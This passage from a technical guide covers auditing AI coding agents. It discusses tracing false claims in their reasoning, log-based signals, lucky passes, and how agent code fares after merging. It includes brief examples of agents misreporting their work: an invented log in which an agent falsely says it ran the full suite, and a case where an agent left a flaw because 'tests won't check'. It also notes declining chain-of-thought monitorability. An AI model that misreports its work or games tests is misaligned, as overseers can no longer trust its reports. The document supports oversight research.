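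An auditor can shorten the list of claims by working backward from the patch. For each changed block of code, the auditor asks what must be true of the existing code or the requirement for the change to work, then looks for the claim that states it. The auditor can drop claims that the agent later corrected. For each false claim that remains, the auditor looks for an input on which the patch would go wrong because of it. In Navidrome, the auditor would try to change the description of another user's public playlist. If the auditor can't find such an input, the claim can be left for later.

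Wang and colleagues traced the claims by hand, after finding out which tests had failed and writing a corrected version of each patch. A team reviewing new work lacks that information. They suggest that an automatic tool could check whether the final patch still relies on a claim and whether later evidence contradicted it, but they haven't tested one. Some phrases in the agent's reasoning are also warning signs, such as a guess that begins with "probably". In one successful trajectory, the agent left a flaw in its patch because it correctly predicted that "tests won't check" for it.

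### What happens when someone corrects a claim

The researchers found at least one key faulty claim in 127 of the 188 failed trajectories (67.6%). To test the link between each claim and its defect, they replayed the trajectory to just before the agent submitted its patch. They then sent a message that corrected the claim and asked the agent to revise the patch.

| Result of correcting one claim | Replays (of 182) |
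|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 (89.0%) |
| The patch passed more tests than before | 34 (18.7%) |
| The patch solved the task | 21 (11.5%) |

The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches. The two newer models fixed the defect every time, but the older ones sometimes ignored or misapplied the correction. For example, when the researchers told Qwen3.6 that a class had a `dict()` method but no `to_dict()` method, the model replaced the faulty call with `dict(obj)`, which was also wrong.

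Most of the repaired patches still failed because they had other defects. In some cases the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour, so the results didn't show the improvement. Correcting all the key claims in a trajectory at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks, which would raise the models' average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

The replays are good evidence that an agent can repair a defect once it has the right information, but weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect. The researchers who wrote the corrections already knew what was wrong with the patch, so their messages also showed the agent where to look. The same researchers then judged whether the agent had fixed the defect. A useful control would have been a message that pointed to the same code without correcting the claim. If the agent repaired the defect just as often with that message, the hint about where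 to look would explain much of the result.

### Turning claims into logic

A program can take over part of the checking from the assessing model. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, a model translates an explanation into *predicates*, which are simple statements in a fixed vocabulary. A logic program then tests whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, some bugs occur when a program uses a variable before giving it a value. To explain such a bug, the predicates have to establish that:

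```
x has no value at line 10, and
the value of x flows to y at line 25, and
the program uses y at line 25
```

If the model's explanation leaves out the middle step, the logic program won't confirm it.

The researchers tried this on 20 real bugs of this kind at Google, with five explanations for each. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logic program confirmed 18 of these at first, and 36 after the model repeated the translation five times and the researchers combined the results. At least one explanation passed for 13 of the 20 bugs. None of the invalid explanations passed, but the method failed to confirm more than half of the valid ones, mostly because the translation left out facts from the explanation.

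In a second experiment, a model judged whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the logic program caught six of those errors. The logic program also rejected three correct answers. One of these was about a `switch` statement that a developer had rewritten as a series of `if` statements with the same effect.

The six catches are less impressive than they look. The logic program treats two functions with different names as different unless it has information to the contrary. By the study's own counts, 12 of the 20 pairs did differ, so a program that always answered "different" would have caught the same six errors. The logic program did better only on equivalent pairs, where it confirmed three of the six that the model had judged correctly.

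A more basic limit is that the researchers tested only whether the conclusion followed from the model's predicates, and left checking those predicates against the code to future work. An explanation that consistently misdescribes the program could therefore pass. In the Navidrome case, the method could have confirmed that the patch would be safe if `isWritable` protected every update, without detecting that `isWritable` doesn't protect them all.

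Program-analysis tools could supply some of the missing facts. CodeQL, for example, lets people search code for patterns such as every path by which a value reaches a function. But *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) warns that rules for such searches take a lot of work to maintain and poorly handle unstated constraints that span several functions. For now, the method suits common, narrow questions that need only a few kinds of predicate to answer, such as whether a value can be missing.

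### Limits of the chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the answer. An agent's chain of thought may not be faithful, and this could lead an auditor to blame the wrong claim for a defect. But whether a claim about the code is true doesn't depend on faithfulness. For example, `isWritable` leaves some updates unprotected regardless of how the model reached its answer. Finding an input on which the patch fails confirms the defect without relying on the agent's account of its reasoning.

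*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that commercial developers may want to hide the chain of thought, for instance because competitors could use it to train their own models. Access to the chain of thought may also become less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and nobody can extract a claim from an assumption that never appears as text.

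Even with the full text, Wang and colleagues found no key faulty claim in 61 of the 188 failed trajectories. Some of these patches contained mistakes the agent made while editing. In one, the agent correctly listed a function that it had to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it there. Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, comparing the reasoning with the patch to check that every change has a stated reason and every decision leads to a change. This could reveal such gaps.

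When no chain of thought is available, a team can apply the same procedure to the agent's visible text. Plans are a good place to start, because they often contain claims about fixes that the agent hasn't investigated. In another Navidrome task, Qwen3.6 stated in the first of 63 steps, before running any commands, how it would prevent a clash between cached images. Checking such a claim before the agent starts editing takes less work than repairing the patch afterward. Messages, change descriptions and code comments also contain claims. For example, the comment "the caller has already checked permissions" is a claim about existing code, and it stays in the repository, where it can mislead the next agent.

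Before the agent submits a patch, a team can also ask it to list the facts about existing code that the patch relies on, with a file and line number for each. An auditor can then check each fact at the base commit and search the log to see whether the agent had opened those lines. The agent may leave out the assumption that matters because it may never have noticed making it. Wang and colleagues studied only chains of thought, so how often this happens is unknown.

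The patch also implies claims that the agent may never have written down. A call to `to_dict()` implies that the class has a method of that name, and a new `validate` method implies that something will call it. A reviewer can list these claims from the changed lines and check them in the repository.

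## Checking how the agent worked and what it reported

Even when the provider hides the chain of thought, a program can search thousands of session logs for details such as whether the agent opened a file before changing it or ran the tests after its last edit. The logs also make it possible to check the agent's claims about its own work, such as "all tests pass".

### Signals a program can compute

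The program first converts each tool call into a type, a target and an outcome. For example, `cat cart.py` is a read of `cart.py`, `grep` is a search, `sed -i` is an edit and `pytest` is a test run. This takes more work than it sounds, because logs come in many formats. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, needed 45 parsers to cover 43 frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent. The program can then apply rules like these:

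| Signal | Rule | Innocent behaviour that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit without reading | The agent edits an existing file that it hasn't opened in the session | It saw the relevant lines in search results or an error message |
| Missed the relevant code | The agent never opens a file that the accepted fix changes | It found a different fix that also works |
| Search loop | Ten or more searches or reads in a row, with no edit or test between them | It is reading carefully in an unfamiliar project |
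| No test after the last edit | No test command follows the last change to source code | The last edit changed only a comment |
| Repeated edits | The agent changes the same lines three or more times | It is building a function in stages, or adding and removing debugging output |
| Ignored error | A command fails, and the agent neither reruns it successfully nor changes anything related | The failure was expected, as when `grep` finds no match |

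The search-loop rule comes from a tool called TraceProbe. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Search loops occurred in 56.1% of the runs that failed the benchmark's tests and 41.1% of those that passed. But they were also more common in runs on hard tasks (67.6%) than on easy ones (34.2%), so task difficulty may explain much of the gap.

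Successful runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to have no test command among the last five actions after the final edit (63.2% compared with 58.2%). On SWE-bench Pro, failed runs were more likely to have none.

The same signal can also mean different things for different agents. Ma and colleagues compared 126 combinations of model and framework, using 64,380 runs. In 47 combinations, runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, but in 48 they were less likely to. An agent that works in short cycles of editing and testing will cause many errors before it reaches a good patch, whereas an agent that mostly explores may be stuck if it causes a string of errors. Testing after an edit was also associated with success in some combinations and with failure in others. Retries may not help predict success at all. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents retried the same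 failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

A rule or threshold that works for one team's agent therefore may not work for another's, so a team needs to test each signal on its own logs, and again after changing the model or the framework.

### Checking the agent's report against the log

Checking a report is more precise, because each statement implies what the log should contain.

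1. Split the report into separate statements about the agent's work.
2. For each statement, write down the command and output that would support it. "All tests pass" needs a run of the whole suite with no failures and no important tests skipped.
3. Find the latest such command in the log and read its output. The exit status can mislead. If the agent pipes the test output through `tail`, the shell normally reports whether `tail` succeeded.
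4. Check that nothing relevant changed afterwards. Shell commands can change files too, for example by running a formatter or restoring an older version.
5. Label the statement *supported*, *contradicted* or *never checked*.

In this invented log, an agent works on an online shop:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the full test suite | 211 passed, 1 failed (`test_refund`) |
| 2 | Reads `cart.py` | File contents |
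| 3 | Edits `cart.py` to round discounts correctly | Edit applied |
| 4 | Runs the cart tests | 18 passed |
| 5 | Edits `cart.py` to move the rounding into a new function | Edit applied |
| 6 | Reports to the user | "I fixed the rounding of discounts and ran the full test suite afterwards. The cart tests pass. `test_refund` was already failing before my change." |

| Statement | Evidence in the log | Label |
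|---|---|---|
| `test_refund` was already failing | It failed at step 1, before any edit | Supported |
| I ran the full test suite afterwards | The only full run came before the edits | Contradicted |
| The cart tests pass | They passed at step 4, but step 5 changed the code they test | Never checked |

The later edits don't affect the statement about `test_refund`, because it concerns the code at the start. A complete log would contain the command for running the full suite, so its absence contradicts the statement that the agent ran it. If the agent delegated work to other agents, the auditor needs their logs too. The log can't settle whether the agent fixed the rounding, because that is a claim about the patch. Checking it takes the kinds of tests and review described in earlier sections.

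A statement the agent never checked may still be true. The auditor can test it by running the cart tests on the submitted patch. If they pass, the statement was true but not properly grounded.

TraceProbe automates a rough version of this check. It flags a run if the agent's final text contains a word such as "fixed", "done" or "resolved" and no successful test or similar check follows the last edit. It flagged 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of successful ones, and on SWE-bench Pro it flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones. The flag is therefore a weak indicator of whether the patch works.

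The flag may also be wrong about what the agent checked. For every combination of model and framework, TraceProbe recorded a passing check in at most 4.4% of runs, yet about 38% of all runs had a test or similar command near the end. Either most of those commands failed or the tool often didn't recognise a pass. A team that builds its own version should compare a sample of the flags with the logs before reporting rates.

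### Comparing a run with the reference patch

On a benchmark, the developers' own fix shows which code mattered. TRAJEVAL, the method that Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, applied to 16,758 runs, uses that fix as its reference. It calculates precision and recall for the agent's actions at three stages. For search, the calculation is:

```
precision = reference files the agent opened / all files the agent opened
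recall    = reference files the agent opened / all reference files
```

The read and edit stages are measured in functions instead of files. If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent reads 20, including both of those, its read recall is 100% and its read precision is 10%. Low precision is normal, since an agent usually has to read code that it won't change.

Kim and colleagues assigned each failed run to the first stage at which recall fell below 50%. If recall was at least 50% at every stage, they attributed the failure to edit quality, meaning the agent changed the right functions but got the code wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, edit quality accounted for 60–69% of failures by the five more capable models with two of the three frameworks. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, it accounted for only 21–33% of failures by the same models with one of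 those frameworks. Agents there more often failed to open the right files or functions. So whether an agent's main weakness is finding the code or changing it depends on the tasks.

The reference is fairly sound for SWE-bench. In 93.7% of 350 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. Those are probably the easier tasks, though, and 8.6% of successful patches had an edit recall below 80%. Some of these patches fixed the bug through entirely different code, so low edit recall doesn't prove that an agent worked in the wrong place.

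The logs also showed 97 failed runs in which an intermediate edit resembled the reference patch before the agent overwrote or damaged it. In five of these runs, the intermediate version was identical to the reference patch and passed the full tests when the researchers submitted it. When a log shows repeated edits to the same lines, an auditor can therefore test the earlier versions as well as the final one.

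TRAJEVAL measures where the agent worked, so two patches that change the same function get the same edit score even if only one is correct. It also needs an existing fix to compare against, so it suits benchmarks and old issues rather than new work.

### Lucky passes

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looks for successful runs in which the agent worked badly. (Podivilov and colleagues have a separate system also called AgentLens, as *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) notes.) It compares each run with a graph built from other runs that passed the same task. The graph has a shared path where those runs took equivalent steps and branches where they differed, so the method can recognise several ways of solving a task.

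A program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. A run gets a higher score out of 100 if it matches the graph and moves from exploration through implementation to verification without much backtracking. A run that passes the tests but scores below 47 is a *lucky pass*. Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) were lucky passes. The program sorted them into five groups:

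| Mechanism | Lucky passes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | The agent made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick change and checked nothing |
| Different but valid | 15 | The agent took an approach that the reference runs hadn't used |
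| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent made a very long, unfocused search |

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% of successful runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked the eight models by the quality of their successful runs instead of their pass rates, every model's rank changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to sixth, and GPT-4o rose from eighth to third. The quality ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rank third just because the 34.9% of attempts in which it succeeded were on easier tasks.

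To validate the method, Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 steps. The program matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. They also tested a closely related score, which ranked a passing run above a failing one about 77% of the time. Simply comparing each run with the most similar passing run did slightly better, at about 81%.

Neither result shows that a lucky pass is more likely than other passes to hide a defect. Showing that would require stronger tests or a maintainer's review of both the lucky patches and the others. The 41 incomplete implementations are the best candidates for such a check, but the program identified them from signals such as low overlap with the reference, so some may be complete fixes that are just short. The 15 runs that took a different but valid approach weren't lucky in the ordinary sense.

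The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues chose it because it best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, then applied it to a differently weighted score. Another weakness is that any passing run can become part of the reference, including one that passed by luck.

### Good process, wrong patch

An agent can find the right code, read it carefully, test its change and still misunderstand the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. They found 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10.

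In one of these tasks, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display on some high-resolution screens and then saves the doubled value with the figure. Each time someone saves and reloads the figure, the resolution doubles again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line fix restores the original value when saving. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it in four files that handle display. The order of its actions would not have revealed the mistake.

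An agent can also solve a task despite a messy process. Shu and colleagues describe two agents working on the same task from the testing tool pytest. One took 10 steps with no failed actions, the other took 49 steps with repeated failures, and both patches passed. In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, an agent running on the model Doubao spent only 0.1% of its steps on testing but solved 78% of the tasks.

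Some failures show in an agent's behaviour, such as when it keeps rerunning a command that can't work. Zhao and colleagues, who studied failed command-line runs, distinguish these from failures that only someone who knows the requirement can recognise. A rule that checks the log without using the requirement can't detect a well-tested solution to the wrong problem.

### How task difficulty distorts comparisons

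*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6–82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and suggested that stopping runs early could save money. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for each of their 19 agents. But all 19 also took more steps on harder tasks, where they failed more often.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks. So the link between length and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

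This doesn't mean that longer runs are better. The comparison controls for the task but not for the agent, and stronger agents may simply take more steps. An invented example shows how both patterns can arise when length itself makes no difference:

| | 10 easy tasks | 10 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 20 steps each, solves 6 | 50 steps each, solves 1 |
| Stronger agent | 25 steps each, solves 10 | 55 steps each, solves 6 |

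The weaker agent's successful runs average 24 steps and its failed runs 41. The stronger agent's average 36 and 55. Each agent's failed runs are longer because they are mostly on hard tasks. But on every task that only the stronger agent solves, its successful run is five steps longer than the weaker agent's failed run. A 50-step limit would stop all four of the stronger agent's failed runs, but also six of its successful ones.

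Other measures have a similar problem. Across the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). These figures compare agents, not individual runs. Each agent tended to behave the same way on simple and complex tasks, so how long it waits before editing is a better indicator of which agent it is than of whether a particular patch is right. To find out whether more reading causes better patches, someone would have to vary how much the same agent reads on the same tasks.

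### Choosing what to inspect and comparing versions

The search loop was TraceProbe's most consistent warning sign, but rejecting every patch from a run with a search loop would discard about two good patches for each bad one and still miss 301 failures. The reported percentages imply that about 1,130 of the 2,500 runs contained a search loop. Of those, about 384 failed the tests and 746 passed.

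The signal does less harm when reviewers use it to choose which runs to inspect, but it helps only a little. About 34% of the flagged runs had failed, compared with 27% of all runs and 22% of the unflagged ones. More specific signals can at least help the reviewer decide where to look. For example, the reviewer can start with a file the agent edited but never opened, or rerun the tests if the agent changed the code after the last test run.

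Process measures are more informative when a team compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks, because task difficulty affects both versions equally. Repeating each task several times helps separate a real change from the variation between runs. The measures can show a change in behaviour before the pass rate moves, or help explain why it moved. In everyday work the tasks change from month to month, so the team should compare similar kinds of task. It might then notice a change like the one a team found in its Claude Code logs in early 2026, when reads per edit fell.

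The team should also change only one thing at a time. Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, solved similar shares of 266 SWE-bench Pro tasks when both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. But in 43.6% of its runs, OpenCode read the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it in between, compared with 16.9% for Claude Code. A team that switched both the model and the framework could easily attribute a behavior to the new model when it came from the framework.

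## What happens to agent-written code after it is accepted

After a team accepts a patch, people run it on inputs that no reviewer tried, and later changes build on it. This can expose defects that every earlier check missed. Several delayed signals help a team find these defects, but factors other than defects also affect each signal.

| Signal | How to compute it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
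| Survival into commits | Share of the agent's lines that end up in the commit | Users also delete correct code |
| Later rewriting | Time until someone changes or deletes a merged line | Some files change often, whoever wrote them |
| Reverts | Share of merged pull requests that a later one undoes | Someone has to notice the problem and choose to undo the change rather than repair it |
| Fixes that point back | Trace the lines that a bug fix changes to the pull request that last touched them | A fix that only adds lines leaves nothing to trace |
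| Incidents | Outages or security breaches traced to a change, per 1,000 merged changes | Traffic, monitoring and luck |
| Earlier tests that fail later | Rerun the tests from all earlier tasks after each change | Some later tasks deliberately change the tested behaviour |

To compute any of these for agents, a team has to know which code an agent wrote. The most exact method is to replay the agent's edits from the session log and mark each line. A label on the pull request is easier to collect, but using it attributes every line to the agent, including those a person corrected. Usage logs show who used an agent in a given month, but not for which change.

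### Survival into commits

SWE-chat is a collection of real sessions from public repositories whose developers installed Entire, a tool that logs command-line agents and links each session to a commit. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, start from the files as they were before the session and replay every edit in order, tagging each line as old or agent-written. They then compare the result with the commit and calculate two rates:

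```
coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote
survival rate     = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its last edit
```

If an agent writes 120 lines, overwrites 20 of them itself, and the user commits 70 of the remaining 100, its coding efficiency is 58% and its survival rate is 70%.

In the September 2026 release, which has almost 18,000 sessions, users deleted about 30% of everything the agents wrote. Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate 65.4%. For the first release, in April, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure, 44% of agent-written code across 6,000 sessions. The rise doesn't show that agents improved, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

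The rates also leave out some of the worst sessions. If a user abandons everything the agent wrote, there is no commit, so the session never enters the collection. A smaller error goes the other way, because code that a user moves to another file or rewrites in a different form can be counted as deleted. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in any form.

Whether a user keeps or deletes agent-written code doesn't show whether the code was right. The user may delete correct code because they changed their mind or wanted a shorter solution. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user and the agent shared the writing. But Semgrep, a program that scans source code for security flaws, found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 added lines in the first group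 and 0.15 in the second. Users who leave all the writing to the agent may also check less of the code.

Code survival is still worth measuring, because it shows when users discard the agent's code or correct it by hand without complaining in the chat.

### Rewriting after the merge

Survival into a commit covers only the period before acceptance. To follow code afterwards, *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories until someone changed or deleted each line, or the study ended. With each pull request weighted equally, the *hazard ratio* for agent lines compared with human lines was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given age, an unchanged agent line was about 17% less likely to be the next one changed or deleted than an unchanged human line in the same repositories.

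The weighting matters because pull requests vary in size. Suppose an agent's largest pull request adds 10,000 lines that nobody touches, and nine others add 100 lines each, all of which someone soon rewrites. About 92% of the lines survive, but only one pull request in ten does. Line tracking also affects the result, because a program may count a moved or reformatted line as deleted. According to the study, the comparison depends on the agent, the merge date and the method of calculation. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up, makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that measurement choices decide the verdict.

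Even an accurate rewriting rate is hard to interpret, because developers rewrite code when requirements change and may leave bad code alone for fear of changing it. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors than the code itself of whether someone would modify agent code. A team should therefore compare agent and human lines in similar files. It should also measure each agent separately, because *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found clear differences between five agents in nesting, branching and comments.

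### Reverts, fixes and incidents

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

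Quality seemed to change little. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests. In the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-labelled work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

A flat share of reverted changes is weaker evidence than it seems. If output doubles and the share stays the same, users encounter twice as many bad changes. Growth also lowers the share, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always a month after merging them. If it merges 1,000 changes in March and 1,250 in April, the 20 reverts in April equal only 1.6% of the changes merged that month.

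Someone also has to notice that a change was bad. At this company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

AI-labelled pull requests were 5.9 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't measure how often AI-labelled work was itself reverted. Measuring that would require tracing each revert back to the original change. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, and their measures don't cover incidents or maintainability.

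Tracing bug fixes back to their origin could give a more specific answer. Git, the usual system for storing a project's history, can list the commit that last changed each line. If a fix rewrites a line from an agent's pull request, that pull request may have introduced the bug. In the NodeBB case, a fix would probably rewrite the agent's faulty comparison of tags, so the trace would work. In flipt, the fix could consist entirely of new lines that call the unused `validate` method. The trace would then find nothing, or would lead to whoever wrote the neighbouring lines. In the company study, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The study lacked the file-level data needed for tracing and couldn't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

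Incidents are the most serious signal and usually the rarest. If one merged change in 1,000 causes an incident, a team that merges 500 changes a month can expect one incident every two months, which is too few to compare two versions of an agent. A written investigation of each incident is more useful than the rate, especially if the team still has the session log.

### Earlier tests that fail later

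Developers can rerun old tests without waiting for a complaint or an outage. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study agents that repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. At each stage, the agent sees only the description of that stage and the code it has written so far. Hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything that earlier stages required.

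None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but passed both the new and older tests at only 14.8%. The difference includes both functions that never worked and functions that a later edit broke. To tell these apart, a team has to store the result of every test at every stage.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the code changed. Their *erosion* score combines each function's cyclomatic complexity with its length:

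```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

A program with one 100-line function of complexity 20 (mass 200) and ten 25-line functions of complexity 4 (mass 20 each) has an erosion score of 0.5, because the large function has half the total mass. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and a second score, for duplicated and wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding near-identical branches for command-line options to the main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines.

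The agents' code had an erosion of 0.68, twice the average of 0.34 for 473 open-source Python repositories. But human developers weren't given the same problems, so part of the gap may come from the tasks.

Correctness and structure both got worse as the problems went on, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. When GPT-5.5's prompt listed wasteful patterns to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed fewer checkpoints (9.2% instead of 14.8%). Two other models also wrote tidier code with this prompt, and neither passed more checkpoints.

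### Untidy structure or broken behaviour

An agent could struggle with earlier agent-written code because the code is hard to understand and extend, or because it already does the wrong thing. A team would refactor to address the first problem, and improve tests and fix bugs to address the second. Two experiments help separate these explanations by giving agents the same task on human-written and agent-written code.

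Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a method called CodeThread in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They remove the bodies of selected functions from a repository and have an agent write new ones. They keep the result only if it passes the existing tests but doesn't already solve the next task. The agent then attempts that task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the developers' original.

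Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Each attempt ran once, and some groups were tiny, so single results are unreliable. Across all models and benchmarks, 454 pairs of attempts had different outcomes, and the attempt on human-written code succeeded in 64.3% of them.

The researchers then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed. Four common measures of complexity and size, applied to the rewritten functions, did not predict this. But when the agent's version changed how the code checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value where the original raised an error. The existing tests accepted both, but the next task could depend on the difference.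 A model that examined the failures linked about a fifth of them to such a change, so most remain unexplained.

CodeThread is good evidence that who wrote the earlier code can affect the next task, but it is weaker evidence about code structure. The agent fills in functions whose names, inputs and locations are already set, so it has little chance to create a bad architecture. The estimates for the complexity measures are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

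*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) varied code cleanliness directly, using six matched pairs of codebases and 33 tasks. Cleaner code didn't change whether the agent finished its task, but it did reduce the agent's footprint. This is further evidence against code structure being the main cause of failure, but the study is small and didn't follow a codebase over many changes.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a setting where their own mistakes can accumulate. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts each of the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Five agent systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The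 table shows how often the final code passed both the new task's hidden tests and all earlier ones.

| State of the agent-built starting point | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

About 68% of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests, and the agents' disadvantage was concentrated in these cases. The 1.9% success rate is low partly by definition, because to succeed the agent had to repair faults that nobody had mentioned. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often from these starting points. In one case, an agent working on a library that reads code changes split its input into lines incorrectly. It reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that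 too, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

Many of the failing tests behind the 68% belong to an earlier task that the agent never completed, so the figure isn't the rate at which agents broke working features. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A team that rejects failed patches wouldn't build on them. The agents also never saw the hidden tests, so an instruction to keep all earlier tests passing helps only if the project has tests for the affected behaviour.

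The two experiments' results seem to conflict for code that passes its tests, since agents still did worse on it in CodeThread but not in SWE-Maintain. The conflict may be small, because SWE-Maintain's estimate for the new task alone is a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1. Some of CodeThread's smaller losses are consistent with that interval. The experiments also used different models and tests, and CodeThread's changes in error handling are differences in behaviour that the tests missed.

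Broken behaviour is therefore the better-supported explanation for agents' short-term failures. SWE-Maintain can't rule out slower structural damage, because it covers only three consecutive changes in repositories with a median of 1,744 lines. Neither experiment had people continue the agents' work, so untidy code may still slow down human developers.

A team's easiest precaution is to run every accumulated test and deal with any failures before an agent starts its next task. CodeThread's results also suggest adding tests for invalid inputs and errors whenever an agent rewrites existing code.

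## Finding error classes that repeat across thousands of sessions

A team can search its session logs for mistakes that agents repeat, but at first it doesn't know which mistakes those are. Someone has to read a sample of sessions, write down what went wrong in each, and build a list of categories from those notes. Social scientists call this *open coding*. Once the list is stable, a model can use it to classify mistakes in the remaining sessions.

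| Step | Choice to make | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the sessions | How many to take from each kind of task, outcome, model version and repository | One busy repository supplies most of the errors |
| Normalise the logs | What to keep and what to shorten | A labeller takes a missing entry for a missing action |
| Choose the unit | Session, episode, step or claim | Long sessions dominate the counts |
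| Describe errors freely | Which error to note when a session has several | An early idea for a category shapes all the later notes |
| Build the codebook | What each class includes and excludes | Two people label the same case differently |
| Label the rest with a model | What evidence the model must quote | The model reports errors that didn't happen |
| Audit the labels | Which labels people check | A habit of the model looks like a habit of the agent |
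| Stop | How many new records may pass without a new class | Rare classes stay hidden |

### Choosing the sessions and the unit

Jarmak recommends a sample that varies in task type, outcome, model version and area of the repository. It should include runs that seem to have succeeded, because failed runs mostly show errors that the existing tests already catch. How often an error appears in such a sample doesn't show how common it is in everyday work, and measuring that takes a separate sample.

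Before anyone starts reading, the team should set aside some whole repositories, rather than single sessions, for testing the finished codebook, because problems persist within a project. In their study of how coding agents fail their users, Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a problem in the same repository also had one, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without a problem.

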